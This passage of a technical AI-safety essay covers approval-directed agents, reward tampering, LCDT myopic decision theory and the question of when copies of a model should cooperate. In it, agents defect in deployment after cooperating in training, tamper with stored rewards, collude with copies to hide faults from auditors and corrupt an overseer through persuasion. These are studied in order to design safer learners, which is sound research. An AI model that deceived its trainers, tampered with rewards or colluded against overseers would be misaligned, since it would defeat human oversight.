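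Judging plans by the current reward function therefore doesn't prevent this change. A TI-considering agent makes the change because it predicts that both sides will then cooperate. A TI-ignoring agent also makes it, but wrongly expects to win the partner's trust and then defect for a payoff of 5, because it plans as if it will keep pursuing its original reward function. After the change, it replans with the new function and cooperates instead.

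The designer could instead write the penalty into the reward function and keep the agent from editing it. The partner can read this penalty as easily as one the agent wrote. The agent then benefits from the commitment without having any reason to change its own rewards, but this works only for commitments the designer foresees.

### What the overseer sees

A designer can also use approval to decide which effects count. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studies an agent that tries to maximise its score from an overseer. The overseer estimates how much utility the agent's action a achieved, given an observation o of the world, in one of two ways:

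evidential overseer: E[U | a, o]
causal overseer: E[U | do(a), o].

The agent also has a decision theory, which it uses to choose the action with the best expected score. Oesterheld proves that the overseer's decision theory determines the agent's behaviour if the overseer sees only the action. The agent's own decision theory determines the agent's behaviour if the overseer's observations reveal the utility so fully that the action adds no information.

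Suppose Newcomb's predictor is right 90% of the time. An evidential overseer who sees only the choice scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. Even a causal agent will one-box for this overseer, because its choice causes the score. A causal overseer holds the box's contents fixed and scores two-boxing $1,000 higher, so every agent two-boxes. If the overseer counts the money before giving a score, both kinds of overseer give the amount of money as the score. An evidential agent then one-boxes and a causal agent two-boxes.

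Once the agent has one-boxed, a causal overseer also believes the opaque box was probably full, so the evidential score is her most accurate estimate of what the agent earned. But if she gives that score, she rewards the agent for one-boxing. To make it two-box, she has to give scores she considers inaccurate.

If designers want the overseer's decision theory to determine the agent's choices, Oesterheld advises having the overseer give scores before making new observations of the world. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. The proof covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, and Oesterheld leaves open which decision theory real learning algorithms follow.

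### Refusing to tamper and still one-boxing

Combining this result with decoupled approval gives a learner that ignores tampering but still one-boxes. Suppose an evidential overseer answers queries without seeing the boxes. The agent has a third option, which is to tamper. The overseer's true approval of tampering is 0, but tampering adds 10,000,000 to any answer given at that step. If the agent tampers with probability q, the average answers are

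about one-boxing: 900,000 + 10,000,000q
about two-boxing: 101,000 + 10,000,000q
about tampering: 10,000,000q.

One-boxing scores highest at every q because δ(k), the overseer's true approval of the action in the query, now includes the advantage of being a predictable one-boxer. The corruption still comes from a separate action, so it drops out.

This method depends on how the overseer reasons. If the predictor reads the agent's probabilities and the overseer knows them too, she learns nothing more about the box from the agent's choice. Even an evidential overseer would then score two-boxing $1,000 higher. To score one-boxing higher, she would have to judge the policy instead of the single action, as functional decision theory does. MacDermott and colleagues write this theory's formula as E[U | do(policy)], which includes the policy's effect on the prediction as well as on the action.

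The overseer also mustn't look in the box before she evaluates the actions. If she sees that it is full, she will value one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000. If she sees that it is empty, she will value them at $0 and $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which evidential and causal decision theory both recommend taking both. Functional decision theory still recommends one-boxing because it does not update on what the agent sees. Decoupled approval normally lets an overseer give feedback after the agent has acted, but here someone would have to hide the outcome from her until she had given it.

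The query itself may also influence the overseer. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent that plans to write a novel full of propaganda in favour of AI. An overseer who reads the novel may be persuaded by it, while one who doesn't read it can't judge its effects. Drawing a separate action doesn't help, because the query has already corrupted the overseer. A learner can therefore avoid tampering and still one-box, but only if its overseer understands the predictor, doesn't see the result too early and can resist persuasion.

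### Ignoring all influence through other agents

Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, propose a rule that doesn't require the designer to judge each channel separately. An LCDT ("lonely CDT") agent reasons causally, but first cuts the last link in every path from its decision to any other agent's decision, including its own future decisions. It still predicts what other agents will do, using a fixed estimate of its own behaviour, but assumes that its actual choice won't affect what they do.

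A designer can try to prevent deception without defining it by making the agent ignore its influence on people. An agent deceives people to influence what they do, so one that thinks it can't influence anyone has no reason to deceive.

In one of Shimi and Hubinger's examples, an agent can't tell whether it is in training or deployment. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the episode, while cooperating earns nothing and lets the agent continue. Defecting in deployment earns 4. With one training step and one deployment step, an agent that defects with probability d earns an average of d + 4d(1 − d), which is highest at d = 5/8. The best policy therefore sometimes cooperates in training so that it can defect later. The LCDT agent doesn't believe its behaviour can affect the overseer, so it always defects. It earns 1 instead of about 1.56, and the overseer finds out during training that it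 is unsafe.

An LCDT agent also ignores its useful influence on people. It wouldn't ask someone to open a door, because it treats the request as having no effect on what they do. If a person scores its answers, it is indifferent between them, so the approval method above can't guide it. An LCDT recommender would have no preference about what to show, since clicking is the user's decision. A path-specific objective can ignore changes in the user's opinions and still count clicks.

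Shimi and Hubinger therefore suggest using LCDT for imitation. The agent would try to match its prediction of what a person would do, or of what an idealised person would do with the help of many copies of themselves. It can do this without influencing the person it imitates.

Commenters on the post raised several objections:

- **The agent's beliefs can contradict each other.** If it burns a man's kite, it must still believe that he is as likely as before to steer the kite left or right. Hubinger accepts this, because the contradiction arises only when the agent decides and doesn't affect what it learns about the world.
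- **The agent can change what other people's choices do.** It could swap the wires behind two buttons, predict which button someone will press, and get the result it wants. Shimi replies that it would have no reason to hide this, so overseers could catch it in training.
- **The agent can do great harm for a tiny gain.** It might delete itself to free disk space, since it assumes that its later self will act the same way regardless. Hubinger replies that LCDT is meant to make such faults visible in training, where designers can correct them.
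- **Imitation may require simulated agents.** An accurate simulation of a person may itself count as an agent, in which case LCDT can't reason properly about how to improve it. Hubinger calls this a real concern.

LCDT also needs a world model that labels every agent. If the model represents a person as a collection of mechanisms, none of which counts as an agent, the incentive to deceive that person returns. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge this weakness. Their rule clearly specifies what to ignore, but it would make most assistants ignore too much, and its safety depends on labels that a learned model may not contain.

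### When cooperation between copies is unsafe

The parameter channel between copies is harder to judge, because cooperation that helps the copies can harm other people. In the Kimi experiment, two copies running market stalls earned more when both kept their prices high, but their customers would have been worse off. The reward measures only how well the copies did, so it leaves out the harm to customers.

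MacDermott and colleagues note that several safety proposals have AI agents police each other. These proposals rely on each agent doing better by exposing the others, whatever the others do. Agents with some decision theories could instead collude against their overseers.

Suppose two copies audit each other's work, and each can report the other's faults or stay silent. If the payoffs match the prisoner's dilemma above, with silence as cooperation, each copy earns 3 when both stay silent and 1 when both report. A policy-gradient learner that ignores the parameter channel learns to report. In an ordinary game, the 2 points each copy loses would count against the learning rule, but here an honest audit requires that loss.

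*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests building agents with a "dumb decision theory". Such agents would always defect against copies of themselves, always two-box, and never turn themselves into agents that behave differently. Causal decision theory meets the first two requirements but fails the last. An agent that expects to meet predictors has a causal reason to rewrite itself as a one-boxer before they make their predictions. LCDT removes this reason because the agent ignores its effect on its own later decisions.

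Even an agent that ignores the link to its copy may cooperate if it is unsure which copy it is. In the post's example, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors lose 1 each. A lone defector earns 2 and the other player loses 1. If there is a 50% chance that the players' actions get swapped, a lone defector earns only (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 on average. That is less than the 1 it would earn by cooperating, so a selfish agent cooperates when the other player does.

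A commenter on the post expects current training methods to make reward-seeking agents defect if they train in multi-agent situations that are similar enough. The commenter also warns that selecting whole policies could lead agents to collude. Kimi did learn to defect, but leading models still favour theories that recommend cooperating with a copy. A company therefore can't assume that copies of its model will report each other.

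Copies trained to defect in audits may also defect when they have to work together. It seems safer to reward copies for their joint result on shared tasks and use a different model for audits, although two models that reason alike might still collude.

These cases lead to different verdicts for different channels:

| Channel | Should the learner ignore it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stored rewards and feedback | Yes | The extra reward is false, and engineers can protect the record from accidents |
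| A reward function that others can read | Yes | The designer can write in any commitment that others need to see |
| A user's preferences | Yes, with limits on behaviour | Removing the incentive doesn't prevent accidental changes |
| The public's reaction to a forecast | Usually | The forecast stays honest, but the designer must check which fixed point it reaches |
| A supervisor's test of the policy | Yes | An agent that counts this effect can learn to pass the test and cheat later |
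| An outsider who reads the policy and rewards a useful commitment | No | Ignoring the reader loses real value, which suitable approval can restore |
| Copies working on a shared task | No, if cooperation harms nobody else | Defection makes every copy worse off |
| Copies checking each other | Yes | Cooperation would mean hiding faults from the overseer |
| The agent's own later circumstances | Only where the state is delicate | A robot should charge its battery but shouldn't make its user gullible |
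| All influence through other agents | Only for an agent that purely imitates | An assistant has to influence people to be useful |
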